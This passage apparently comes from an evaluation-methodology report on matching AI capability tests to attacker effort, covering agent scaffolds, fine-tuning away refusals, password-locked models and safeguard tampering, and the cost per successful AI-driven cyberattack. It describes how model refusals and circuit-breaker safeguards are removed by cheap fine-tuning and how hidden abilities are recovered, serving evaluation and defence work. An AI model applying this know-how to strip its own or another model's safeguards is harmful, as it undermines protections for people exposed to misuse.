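Free scaffolds also give an attacker different agents to try. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 software repair tasks. The best agent solved 147. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by every agent. An attacker who can check the results could try each agent in turn and solve all 184, while a tester who runs only the best agent would miss 37 of them. Some of those 37 probably reflect the extra attempts, since five runs with one scaffold would also solve more tasks than a single run. The comparison doesn't separate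 this effect from that of the different designs.

Work on one scaffold transfers unevenly to other models and tasks. AISI describes current elicitation methods as "inconsistent and poorly transferable across models and tasks". In METR's preliminary measurements, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. In *DCAS* (2026), every fine-tuned model did worse with at least one scaffold that wasn't used in training.

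A public scaffold can perform worse than a very simple one. In METR's 2024 tests, versions of two well-known open-source agents, AutoGPT and a LangChain implementation of ReAct, performed noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. Downloading a scaffold takes no skill, but an attacker still has to find one that suits the model and the target, and notice when a scaffold is a poor fit.

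Evaluators can add to the supply of scaffolds available to attackers. A contributor to the online discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that evaluators either miss capabilities and create false confidence, or do elicitation work in public that improves everyone's agents. An evaluator can avoid some of that public improvement by publishing the hours, the starting point and the scores while keeping the scaffold private. But outsiders then can't repeat the test, so they can't easily tell whether the elicitation was good.

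### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

Early scaffolds made up for weaknesses in models that developers have since reduced, such as poor planning and a tendency to repeat mistakes. If newer models handle these things themselves, elaborate scaffolds should help them less. In a fairly direct test of this in 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, scaffolds that each developer had optimised for its own models, with the same models in METR's general-purpose scaffolds.

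METR resampled its results and counted how often the commercial scaffold gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code's result barely changed when METR raised its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why it did no better than ReAct.

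These results don't rule out a benefit from specialised scaffolds. People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help even though there was no user. METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, an untested version of the model, might do much better in Codex, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so specialised hacking tools might make a bigger difference. Both tested models have since had several successors.

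All the scaffolds compared were capable, since even the simple ReAct loop gave the model tools and let it react to results. The comparison therefore suggests that extra planning features add little, but it doesn't show how a model performs without a tool it needs. Palisade's Claude Code agent wasn't set up to work with external machines, and better planning could not have made up for that. Long runs also depend on the scaffold for context compaction.

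Better models can also benefit more from some techniques. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that many enhancements worked only on large enough models, and that prompting a model to reason step by step typically helped larger models more. A technique may therefore be useless with a weak model, valuable with a better one and unnecessary once developers build it into the model. This means a scaffold may be worth trying on a new model even if it didn't help an earlier one.

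If newer models do need less engineering, a simple scaffold will bring testers closer to measuring the models' full ability, and attackers closer to using it. Someone at Zhang's second level of sophistication, who can run a model but not build tools around it, would then get results that used to require the engineering skills of the third level.

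## Fine-tuning effort and access to the model's weights

Anyone who can use a model can build a scaffold around it, but an attacker who wants to fine-tune it also needs a way to change its weights.

### Who can retrain a model

The easiest way for an attacker to get a model's weights is to download an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model can update its filters, watch for misuse or shut the model down, but Zhang points out that these options disappear once the weights are public. A release is also permanent, so the developer has to consider what attackers will be able to afford in a few years.

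An attacker could retrain a closed model by stealing its weights, which usually means breaking into the developer's systems. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer can supply training data and use the retrained model, but never receives the weights. This would be riskier for an attacker, because the developer can inspect the data and close the account.

An attacker with access then needs computing time, suitable data and skill in machine learning. Running a model can take little hardware. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these open-weight models fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 GB. Training takes more memory than running, but an attacker can rent chips by the hour. Suitable data is harder to get. For example, to teach a model to spot mistakes in laboratory work, someone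 has to collect realistic mistakes and know the correct procedure.

### Why evaluators remove refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal scores zero on a capability test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the released version of gpt-oss-120b scored 0% on long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After further training, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

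Evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Wallace and colleagues made one by adding a training stage that rewarded compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks.

For an open-weight model, a helpful-only test assumes very little about the attacker. "Uncensored" versions of many open-weight models are already public, so even someone who can't train a model can download an uncensored one. For a closed model, the test assumes the attacker can get past the model's refusals by means such as a jailbreak or a series of harmless-looking questions. Wallace and colleagues treat the helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, as an upper bound on what such an attacker could get.

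Refusals matter much less in the hacking tests, where the original gpt-oss-120b never refused a task and the ordinary version of o3 refused only 0.7% of the time.

### The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case study

Removing refusals gives an attacker the abilities a model already has. Wallace and colleagues also wanted to know how much more dangerous a well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss-120b through malicious fine-tuning, their term for training it specifically for biology or hacking.

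The assumed attacker has technical expertise, strong training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of, for example, "7 figures USD" ($1 million to $10 million). They could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss-120b from scratch.

The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, in which a model tries tasks and learns from scores for its answers, so they were probably more skilled and better equipped than most attackers with the same budget. But they don't report how much of that budget their training used. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of open-weight models that resist retraining, notes that the OpenAI paper doesn't give the number of training steps or examples.

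For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to search the web and to answer specialist questions. They added material on finding errors in laboratory protocols because the model was furthest behind experts there in early tests. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with o3 and, in biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows the results.

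| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure practical knowledge in biology | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long questions on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from all three |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
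| Four outside biology tests, on average | Similar | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional hacking challenges | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks, without hints | Neither solved any | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. An attacker could at least remove the refusals for far less than a million dollars. The specialised training had less effect, and the model was still worse than experts at debugging protocols.

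The model improved only slightly on the professional hacking challenges, and the gain could be due to chance. It mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising approaches too soon. It had already had a lot of general training as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that hacking practice didn't fix these problems. They also tried training it on another model's successful runs and having it choose among several possible actions at each step. No method added more than four percentage points.

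They then estimated how far repeated attempts would take an attacker, using a modified version of the pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The extra number, α, accounts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is 0.5, a hundred attempts count as only ten independent ones. They estimated from their fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching a private copy of a program for weaknesses, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay undetected on a live system.

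The figure of 367 is a forecast that depends on the assumed curve. OpenAI's model card reports 16 runs per hacking challenge, so if the researchers used the same runs here, they extrapolated far beyond their data.

### How the results led to a release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level. Because the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did no better than o3 overall, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it was also below High in both biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss-120b.

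OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to the danger from open-weight models already available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored close to gpt-oss-120b. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the competing models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them, which strengthens OpenAI's argument.

But a developer can't rely on that argument indefinitely. If each new open-weight model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass the comparison while the models gradually reach High. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend also considering a model's absolute level of risk.

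The results for gpt-oss-120b are also a poor guide to newer open-weight models. Without hints, the fine-tuned model couldn't finish any of five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI rated as easy. But the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of NIST's runs. A model that already manages its time and tools well may gain much more from practice at hacking, because failures in those general skills no longer hide the benefit. Developers of newer models would therefore need to repeat the fine-tuning test.

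### What outside reviewers questioned

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 working days. METR marked six as urgent and judges that OpenAI carried out five of them and part of the sixth. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all its outside reviewers, including METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and says it acted on 11. It declined, for example, to use a stronger scaffold across all the tests because it expected little further gain.

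METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI hasn't published the scores at which a model would count as High. The company told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore can't check the most important step in the argument. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and fell short only on finding errors in protocols. If that fourth test doesn't accurately measure what stops a novice, a model being weaker than o3 is much less reassuring.

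METR had also asked what computing power, skill and data OpenAI assumed a *low-resource* attacker would have. METR accepts the published description as an answer, but the attacker described is an expert with millions of dollars, and the threshold is about helping novices. The description fits the threshold only if the expert trains a model that novices can then use.

That could happen without any malicious expert. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own work and then releases the weights. OpenAI excluded from the study cases like this, in which someone has more resources than the assumed attacker. But a novice who downloads the start-up's model benefits from its entire training budget. The tester of an open-weight model therefore needs to consider how much training anyone is likely to do and then share, which may be far more than the attacker's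 own budget would allow.

### How little training can recover a hidden ability

Fine-tuning can take very little effort when a model already has an ability but doesn't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the models without the password, and compared the results to each model's performance with the password to see how much of the hidden ability they had recovered.

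On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because each answer contains so little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked abilities on other kinds, including abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password.

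The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, they recovered only part of the ability, however many answers they used. Reinforcement learning often worked when they had no good examples but could recognise a good answer, though it was less reliable and needed reasonable answers to start from. An attacker trying to unlock a hidden ability may therefore need very little computing, but still needs either a few expert examples or a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

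These models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and an artificially hidden ability may be easier to recover than a naturally hidden one. The method also doesn't test for abilities the model never had, and the researchers say it doesn't measure the effect of very large fine-tuning runs that teach something new.

Later work on safeguards is consistent with these results. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier techniques for making open-weight models resist tampering consistently fail within several hundred training steps or fewer. Developers mostly apply these techniques after a model has learned the dangerous material, so much of it probably remains for an attacker to recover.

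### Resistance measured in training steps

O'Brien and colleagues removed documents on potentially dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, to try to prevent them from learning the material. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. They report substantial resistance to up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training.

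In one training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the software adjusts the weights once. The number of steps is therefore an incomplete measure of effort, because batches differ in size:

examples processed = steps × examples per batch

O'Brien and colleagues compared attacks from ten earlier papers, four of which stopped at 20 steps or fewer. Łucki and colleagues (2024) ran up to 3,000 steps with one example in each, or up to 3,000 examples in all. Qi and colleagues (2024) ran only up to 1,000 steps, but with as many as 64 examples in each, so they may have used 64,000 examples, about 21 times as many. By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' own attack used 160,000 examples.

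Claims that a filtered model resists fine-tuning also depend on how much knowledge fine-tuning could have restored. On a version of the benchmark without easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 34%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers had stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full benchmark, so even that model fell short of expert knowledge. The results are good evidence that filtering can withstand more fine-tuning than other safeguards, but they don't show how a much more capable model would respond to the same attack.

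Milder filtering may have much less effect. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that reduction, and found no clear difference in biology performance after removing both models' refusals.

An attacker can also supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, prevented this by disrupting how the model processes dangerous topics. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the passages, none of the defended models resisted. The filtered models' resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning therefore applies to an attacker who doesn't give the model documents to read.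 O'Brien and colleagues add that if dangerous information is easy to find by searching, a person could get it without the model, so the model may offer little extra help.

Circuit breaking used on its own quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Someone adapting a model for an innocent purpose could therefore remove that safeguard by accident.

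### What these amounts of training would cost

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. The table's costs for this and other amounts of training assume $4.50 per chip-hour, the rate implied by the Princeton article's $36 for eight hours on an H100. An H200 may cost somewhat more, and these figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments.

| Training | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
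|---|---|---|
| One round of self-training in Wei and colleagues' hacking tests | 7 | $32 |
| The 10,000-step attack by O'Brien and colleagues | 34 | $150 |
| Training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch | 15,632 | $70,000 |
| The budget assumed by Wallace and colleagues | 220,000 to 2.2 million | $1 million to $10 million |
| Training gpt-oss-120b from scratch | 2.1 million | $9.5 million |

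The 10,000 steps of training cost $150, which almost anyone who knew how to do it could afford. A criminal group could easily pay for an attack ten or a hundred times as long, which the published result doesn't cover. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, but the models may not have reached their limit by then. As with a token budget, plotting the score against the number of steps would show whether it was still rising.

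An attacker with $70,000 could in principle train a model of the same size without any filtering, so even a perfect safeguard on a model this small would stop only people with less money or skill than that. Retraining gpt-oss-120b from scratch would cost far more, but at this price, the top of Wallace and colleagues' assumed budget range would cover the computing for the entire original training run. At the upper end, their assumption that the attacker can't build such a model therefore depends on the attacker lacking the expertise and data, rather than the money for chips.

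## Converting a test's limits into money

An attacker pays for fine-tuning once but pays to run the agent on every attempt. The running costs depend on the same limits that an evaluator sets for a test, so the evaluator can convert those limits into an approximate bill and ask who could afford it.

### The cost formula

An attacker's total spending has three parts:

total spend = L + F + k × T × c

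L is the cost of engineering labour, F is the cost of fine-tuning, k is the number of attempts, T is the number of tokens per attempt, and c is the price per token.

Suppose an attacker pays an engineer $100 an hour for 17 hours, the time spent on the competition agent Imperturbable. The attacker then spends $32 on one round of self-training and makes 59 attempts at $10 each. The total is $1,700 + $32 + $590, or $2,322, and nearly three-quarters of it is labour.

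Many attackers would need much less labour than this. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which Claude Code carried out complex offensive tasks from simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. A person stepped in only to work around hung processes. For someone who works this way, L is little more than the time needed to install the software.

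The price per token, c, is an average of several prices. Providers charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads, and they give a large discount on text it has read before (cached text). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of cached text at around a tenth of the normal rate. The discount matters a lot for agents, because most of the text they read is repeated.

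Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens for new text, $0.50 for repeated text and $25 for text the model writes. A 50-million-token run might contain 48 million repeated tokens, 1.5 million new ones and 0.5 million written ones. It would cost $24 + $7.50 + $12.50, or $44. Without the discount for repeated text, it would cost $260. An evaluator who multiplies the token budget by the advertised price can make an attack look several times more expensive than it is.

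### What a first success costs

Let C be the cost of one run (T × c) and p the chance that it succeeds. An attacker always pays for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the attacker is back at the start. If N is the average number of attempts needed, then:

N = 1 + (1 − p) × N, so N = 1/p

The expected cost of a first success is therefore C/p. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, it is $200.

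An attacker who has exactly $200 could still be unlucky. Twenty attempts at 5% each all fail 36% of the time. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs enough attempts that 1 − (1 − p)^k is at least 0.95:

k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the attacker needs 59 runs, which cost $590. When p is small, k is close to 3/p, so a 95% chance of success costs about three times the average cost of one success.

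| Success rate per run | Expected cost of a first success | Budget for a 50% chance | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $690 | $2,990 |
| 5% | $200 | $140 | $590 |
| 30% | $33 | $20 | $90 |
| 60% | $17 | $10 | $40 |

These amounts assume $10 a run, independent attempts and no penalty for failure.

The formula also shows when engineering is worth paying for. If 17 hours of work at $100 an hour doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, the expected cost of a success would fall from $200 to $100. The work would cost $1,700 and save $100 per target, so an attacker who can retry freely would save money overall only with more than 17 targets. With a single target, that attacker would do better to buy more runs. For an attacker who gets only one try, the engineering may be worth the money even for a single target.

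### Published costs of runs and successes

AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average across a mixture of tasks. Irregular's costs, which AISI published alongside its own, show how much the cost depends on the difficulty of the task.

| Tasks | Limit on each run | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
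| Irregular's easier challenges | 1,000 turns | Under $1 on average |
| Irregular's medium and most hard challenges | 1,000 turns | Up to $20 on average |
| A few of Irregular's hardest | 1,000 turns | Close to $100 |

If an agent succeeded 5% of the time at each level, the expected cost of a success would range from under $20 on the easier challenges to nearly $2,000 on the hardest.

The cost per success in a test is an estimate of C/p. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting it next to the success rate. On a challenge about a misused encryption scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so a success cost $224. On a harder challenge that involved moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, so a success cost $965.

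Irregular argues that a reader who sees "1.7%" will think the model can't really do the task, while a reader who sees "$224" will realise that almost any criminal could pay for it. The argument is convincing for criminals who attack many targets and lose little when an attempt fails. As Irregular acknowledges, it doesn't apply to a spy who would be exposed by one failure.

A cost per success can look more precise than it is. A success rate of 4.16% could come from just one success in 24 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the rate would then run from 0.1% to 21%, and the true cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

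An average over many tasks can also hide the expensive ones. Suppose each run costs $10, and an agent succeeds 50% of the time on one task and 1% of the time on another. Each success costs an average of $20 on the first task and $1,000 on the second. Pooling equal numbers of runs from both tasks gives a cost per success of $39, which describes neither task. *Beyond Success Rate* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of Cybench's hacking challenges at $1.16 per solved challenge. That is a fair price for a typical Cybench challenge, but an attacker facing a problem like the unsolved 6% can't assume that even $100 would be enough.

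When no run succeeds, the cost per success is undefined. Irregular recommends stating how much the tester spent before stopping, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. The confidence bound for zero successes quantifies that difference. After n failed runs costing C each, the success probability p is below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, so the expected cost of a success is above roughly C × n/3, a third of the money spent. A success therefore probably costs more than $3,300 on average if the tester spent $10,000 without one, compared with more than 67 cents if the tester stopped after $2.

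All these figures leave out some of an attacker's expenses. *Beyond Success Rate* counts the cost of the model and some paid tools, but excludes servers, storage and human reviewers' time. Irregular notes that a sophisticated attacker who has invested in better tools may pay less per success than the tester did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the tester's scaffold may pay more. It suggests adding a safety margin to allow for better-equipped attackers.

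### The cheapest budget per success

AISI and Irregular found that, on their difficult challenges, the cost per success first falls and then rises as the token budget grows. With a very small budget, hardly any run succeeds, so the cost of each success includes many failed runs. A larger budget lets more runs succeed, which lowers the cost per success. Eventually, most of the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the problem, and the cost rises again.

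AISI's hypothetical model (5% at 2 million tokens, 30% at 50 million) illustrates this. The table is based on three assumptions: each doubling of the token budget adds the same number of percentage points, a run costs $0.20 per million tokens in its budget (AISI's average of $10 for 50 million), and every run uses its full budget.

| Token budget | Success rate | Cost of a run | Cost per success |
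|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | $0.30 | $11 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $0.60 | $7 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

AISI suggests that finding the low point of the curve can help evaluators measure capability without overspending. But the low point in this example is at about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds 8% of the time, so an evaluator who stopped there would miss most of what the model can do.

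The low point is the best budget for an attacker who can retry freely and doesn't care which target they compromise. An attacker who gets one attempt at a valuable target would much rather pay $10 for a 30% chance of success than 60 cents for an 8% chance. A low budget may also be useless against a hard target, such as The Last Ones, which requires at least 30 million tokens.

A determined attacker should keep raising the budget until the next increase costs more than it is worth. In the example, going from 25 million to 50 million tokens costs another $5 and adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate. If the attacker expects to make $10,000 from a successful attack, those 5 points are worth about $500. The next doubling costs $10 and is also worth about $500. If each doubling kept adding 5 points, the attacker would stop only when a run cost about $500, or 2.5 billion tokens. The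 success rate would probably level off before then, but a valuable target can still justify a budget well above the cheapest one.

Real results show the same difference on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Success Rate*, the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the Cybench challenges with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with $2.10. Raising the limit added at most $1.30 to each of the 23.9% of runs that hadn't yet succeeded, so each additional success cost at most about $3. That may be well above the average cost of a success, but few attackers would refuse to pay it.

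The potential profit also depends on how many victims one piece of work can reach. lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a simple model from *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a 2025 paper by Carlini and others:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

If the work costs $965 and each victim yields $100, the attacker profits from the tenth victim onwards. If it costs $100,000, the attacker needs more than a thousand victims to profit. Cheaper attacks therefore make it worthwhile to target software with few users, which criminals once had little reason to study.

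### The winning run and the whole search

Reports of attacks often give the cost of the successful run, which can be a tiny part of what the attacker had to spend. In Irregular's harder challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the agent stopped as soon as it reached the goal. Failed runs mostly continued to the limit and cost about $42 each. There were about 23 failed runs for every success, so the average cost per success, including failures, was $965.

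The gap was larger in a real search for unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for weaknesses in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. One of them, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

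The model first ranked the project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. Each agent then concentrated on a different file, starting with the most promising. The thousand runs therefore weren't repeated attempts at one task, and their chances of success varied, so the pass@k formula doesn't apply directly.

The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. The search produced several dozen other findings, and if there were 40 in all, each cost at most $500. But the flaw that crashes machines was the most serious, so an attacker who needed one that serious would have spent the whole $20,000 on a single success. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found several important flaws, though the one that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail would be hard to turn into a working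 attack.

A price based on finding one serious flaw is unreliable, because a second search of a similar system might find one after a hundred runs or find nothing after a thousand. The $20,000 also covers only the search. An attacker who wanted to do more than crash a machine would also have to pay to build an exploit.

Testers can confuse the two costs when they design a task. If they give the agent only the file that contains the flaw, they measure something close to the $50 cost, which is relevant to an attacker who already knows where to look, for instance because the developer has published a fix. If they give it the whole operating system, they measure the $20,000 cost, which is relevant to an attacker who has to search.

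The extra cost of searching is sometimes smaller. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents received either a single website or a whole domain that hosted nine challenges. Searching the domain raised the cost of finding a flag by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The agents jumped between sites, often failed to follow up good leads, and didn't solve all nine challenges. A success still cost only $1 to $10, but a domain with nine planted weaknesses is much easier to search than an operating system that experts have studied for decades.

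### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling fast, though researchers disagree about the rate, so a cost per success is accurate only for the date of the test.

Epoch AI used six benchmarks to calculate how fast the price per token had fallen for models that could match a given score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. Across all the scores examined, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were recent and might not continue. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, so they are now rather old.

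Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell more slowly, by about 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is closer to what an attacker pays than the price per token. A model that reasons at length can have a low price per token but still be expensive to use because it writes many more tokens. They also used later prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, which excludes the early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and drew on nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

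*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measured how long prices took to halve within each part of the market. The halving time was 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship models showed no clear trend. These declines look slow partly because the measure doesn't hold capability fixed. An economy model in 2026 is far more capable than one from 2024, so a buyer who pays half the price also gets a better model.

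The next table converts each estimate into the buying power of an attacker who has $10,000 to spend a year from now.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | What $10,000 buys a year later, at today's prices | Time for the price to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fastest case | 900-fold | $9 million | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | $400,000 | 7 to 8 months |
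| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7-fold | $117,000 | 11 months |
| Epoch AI, slowest case | 9-fold | $90,000 | 13 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 5.3-fold | $53,000 | 17 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software repair | 4.7-fold | $47,000 | 18 months |
| Du, economy models | 1.9-fold | $19,000 | 3.7 years |
| Du, mid-range models | 1.6-fold | $16,000 | 5.1 years |

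How fast prices fall matters most when successes are rare. At $10 a run, an attacker with $10,000 can make 1,000 attempts. If the agent succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, the attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success today. A year later, the same money would give a 17% chance if prices fell 1.9-fold, 41% if they fell 5.3-fold and 98% if they fell 40-fold.

A tester can use the same figures to decide how long a result will last. If prices fall by a factor of f each year, a test meant to stay valid for t years needs a budget f^t times the attacker's present one. To cover a $10,000 attacker for a year, the tester would have to spend $53,000 on the task if prices fell at Gundlach and colleagues' rate for science questions, or $400,000 at Epoch AI's rate for the same subject. Few testers could afford the second amount for every task, so most would find it cheaper to repeat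 the test every few months.

The best general assumption is probably that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, because that estimate includes the number of tokens models use and rests on newer data. But none of these studies priced hacking or biological work. The closest task to hacking is software repair, for which Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 prices, and their 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%. Prices may also fall faster for the abilities that worry evaluators most. On the science questions, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

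### Why the newest models cost more to test

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, but the best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Better models were often larger and reasoned for longer, and the extra tokens outweighed the drop in price per token. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI's o3 in its most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

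As runs become more expensive, a testing team with a fixed budget can do fewer of them each year. If $10,000 pays for 1,000 runs of this year's best model, it will pay for about 333 runs of next year's if the cost per run triples, and about 56 if the cost rises 18-fold. The team may respond by cutting attempts or token budgets just as models become better at using them.

The same trend affects attackers. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best performance may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. At first, only well-funded groups could then afford a new ability, and poorer attackers would get it later. If an attack costs $100,000 today and its price falls 5.3-fold a year, it will cost $10,000 in about 17 months.

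The price of a closed model seldom falls after its release, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one price change for a closed model in their data. Attackers save money mainly by switching to a newer or smaller model that can do the same work. To estimate future misuse, a developer therefore has to consider when someone else will offer the same ability for less, and with what safeguards, as well as how cheap its own model will become.

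Open-weight models make the question of safeguards urgent, because a closed model's safeguards no longer hinder an attacker once an open-weight model catches up. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year, which fits the four-month gap AISI found for GLM-5.2 in hacking. Open-weight models are also often cheap. In the science results that Gundlach and colleagues collected, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

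An open-weight model can also become cheaper to run without changing, because companies compete to host it and anyone who rents chips benefits from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware costs for the same performance fall by 30% a year. At that rate, hardware improvements alone would let $10,000 buy as much computing in a year's time as about $14,300 buys today.

Irregular recommends that evaluators repeat their tests regularly or publish token counts along with dollar costs. With the token counts, a reader can recalculate the cost when prices change. But this works only for the tested model, because a newer one may need fewer tokens or succeed more often. Both changes make a successful attack cheaper, according to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*. Cost per success is T × c/p, where T is the number of tokens per attempt, c is the price per token and p is the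 success rate, so the effects multiply. If the token count and the price per token both halve and the success rate doubles, a success costs an eighth as much.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose a way to follow all these changes together. They argue that AI's main danger in hacking is that it makes difficult stages of an attack cheap, and they suggest measuring this the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. The "basket of cyber goods" would be a set of typical attacks, which evaluators would update as real attackers change their methods. If evaluators regularly measured the cost per success on such a basket, they would no longer have to borrow a rate of price decline from science questions and mathematics.

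## What policies and evaluators say about matching the attacker

A cost per success shows who could afford an attack, but before running a test, an evaluator has to decide whose money, time and skill the test should represent. Several developers' policies and a European code of practice address this decision, and most say the tester's effort should match the attacker's in some way. They differ on how close the match should be, and few describe the attacker in enough detail for an outsider to check the match.

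### What the developers promise

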